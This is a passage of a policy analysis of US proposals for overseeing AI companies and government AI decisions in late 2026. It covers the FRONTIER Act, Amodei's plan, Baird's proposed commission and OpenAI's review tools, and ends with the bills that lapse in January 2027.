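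David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation to serve itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can pay for assessments and evaluators more easily than a small rival, and Anthropic would have a say in what counts as a good test. Lawmakers can deal with the first problem by exempting smaller developers, as the FRONTIER Act does with its heaviest duties. Limiting the companies' influence over the tests is harder, because most of the experts work for them or used to.

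Regulatory capture can also happen without legislation, since the secret framework for reviewing models already favours the companies that have seen it. A statute would at least give start-ups a published text and a chance to object.

Amodei's plan raises a different problem for review. Both sides can test a finished model that officials restrict, but if officials block a training run, a judge would have to assess a forecast of what the model might do. Courts tend to defer to the government on forecasts about security, as the Supreme Court did in *Egan*. A power to block training would therefore need stricter limits than a power to delay a release. For example, officials might have to state in advance which measured abilities in the previous model would justify a block.

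### A commission on AI risk

Zoë Baird, a former adviser to President Biden's commerce secretary, thinks Congress needs help before it can write such a law. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission of congressional leaders, former officials, independent experts, and people from public interest groups and companies, including AI developers. The commission would issue its first report after six months. It would examine the federal government's role and abilities, companies' duties, information sharing, and agreements with other countries, including China.

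Her main precedent is the period after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Markle Foundation, which she ran, convened a private task force that within six months published a plan for sharing intelligence between agencies. Agencies began to adopt it while the official commission was still at work, and Congress later put many of the same ideas into law. The example shows that outsiders can move quickly, but their success owed a lot to the attacks, which had already persuaded both parties to act.

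Her questions are mostly about how the government should supervise companies. She doesn't directly ask who should supervise the government when it restricts a model or drops a supplier. Congress could add that question and give the commission the power to subpoena documents and see classified ones. Without those powers, a commission would have to rely on officials to cooperate voluntarily, as the five senators did. Baird wrote in October that the work should start at once so the new Congress would be ready by spring. A commission created in January would deliver its first report in July at the earliest.

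The main proposals would open quite different things to review:

| Proposal | What it would open to review | Who would review it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders against models, and large developers' safety practices | The Commerce Department, federal courts, four committees and private verifiers | Introduced in July; no floor vote |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers' safety practices, among many other subjects | Mainly federal officials | Discussion draft |
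| Obernolte's bill on CAISI | The testing centre's duties and funding | Congress | Approved in committee in June |
| Gillibrand's bill | Military uses of AI, and security incidents at suppliers | The Armed Services committees | Not enacted |
| Amodei's plan | Developers' risk assessments and training runs | The government and outside evaluators | Proposal only |
| Baird's commission | The government's role and companies' duties in general | The commission, reporting to Congress | Proposal only |

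Most of the bills before Congress would do more to hold companies accountable than to hold officials accountable. The FRONTIER Act and Gillibrand's bill are the exceptions, but each covers only part of what the government did in 2026.

### Whether AI tools would help the overseers

OpenAI offers oversight bodies training, credits and tools because it believes they cannot keep up with the volume of work. It plans to test software that helps reviewers reconstruct a decision made with AI, including the system's inputs and outputs and which other tools it used. The company promises that the tools will work with other developers' models "where feasible", and that people will still decide whether the government acted lawfully.

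Two months earlier, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had told a House subcommittee that a different obstacle, excessive secrecy, was thwarting congressional oversight (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, 2026). Some of this secrecy comes from officials who classify too much, and some from rules that protect suppliers' commercial information. Where both apply, mistakes may never come to light. Guariglia wants Congress to write its own law on classification instead of leaving the system to the president.

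Guariglia's diagnosis fits decisions about AI companies better. Officials could have answered most of the senators' nine questions with a few documents, and software can't help a committee read documents that an agency refuses to hand over. OpenAI's argument is stronger for an agency's own use of AI, because a surveillance programme might produce millions of automated judgements in a month and a committee's staff could check only a tiny sample by hand.

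Guariglia warned in his testimony that busy officials may "rubber-stamp" an AI system's conclusions because they have no time or procedure for checking them. An inspector general's staff could likewise accept an AI summary of ten thousand records that omits a crucial one. They could reduce the risk by checking a random sample of the records themselves, and by using a tool from a different company than the one that built the system under review.

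### What lapses in January

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bills that have not become law will expire then, as will subpoenas from House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to pass two AI safety bills through a fast-track procedure. The Remote Access Security Act, which only the House has passed, will also expire. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it will need a new number and new votes.

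Executive Order 14409, the secret framework and the companies' nonbinding accord do not expire when this Congress ends, so the executive's arrangements will remain in place while the new Congress starts again on legislation.

Democrats will then choose the committee chairs, decide who has to testify and issue the subpoenas. Passing a law will be harder, since it needs President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. In September he called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", as Lau and colleagues also report. He might still accept a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which would give his commerce secretary a clear power to stop a model. He has much less reason to sign one that mainly limits his officials, so Democrats who want such limits will probably have to attach them to spending bills.
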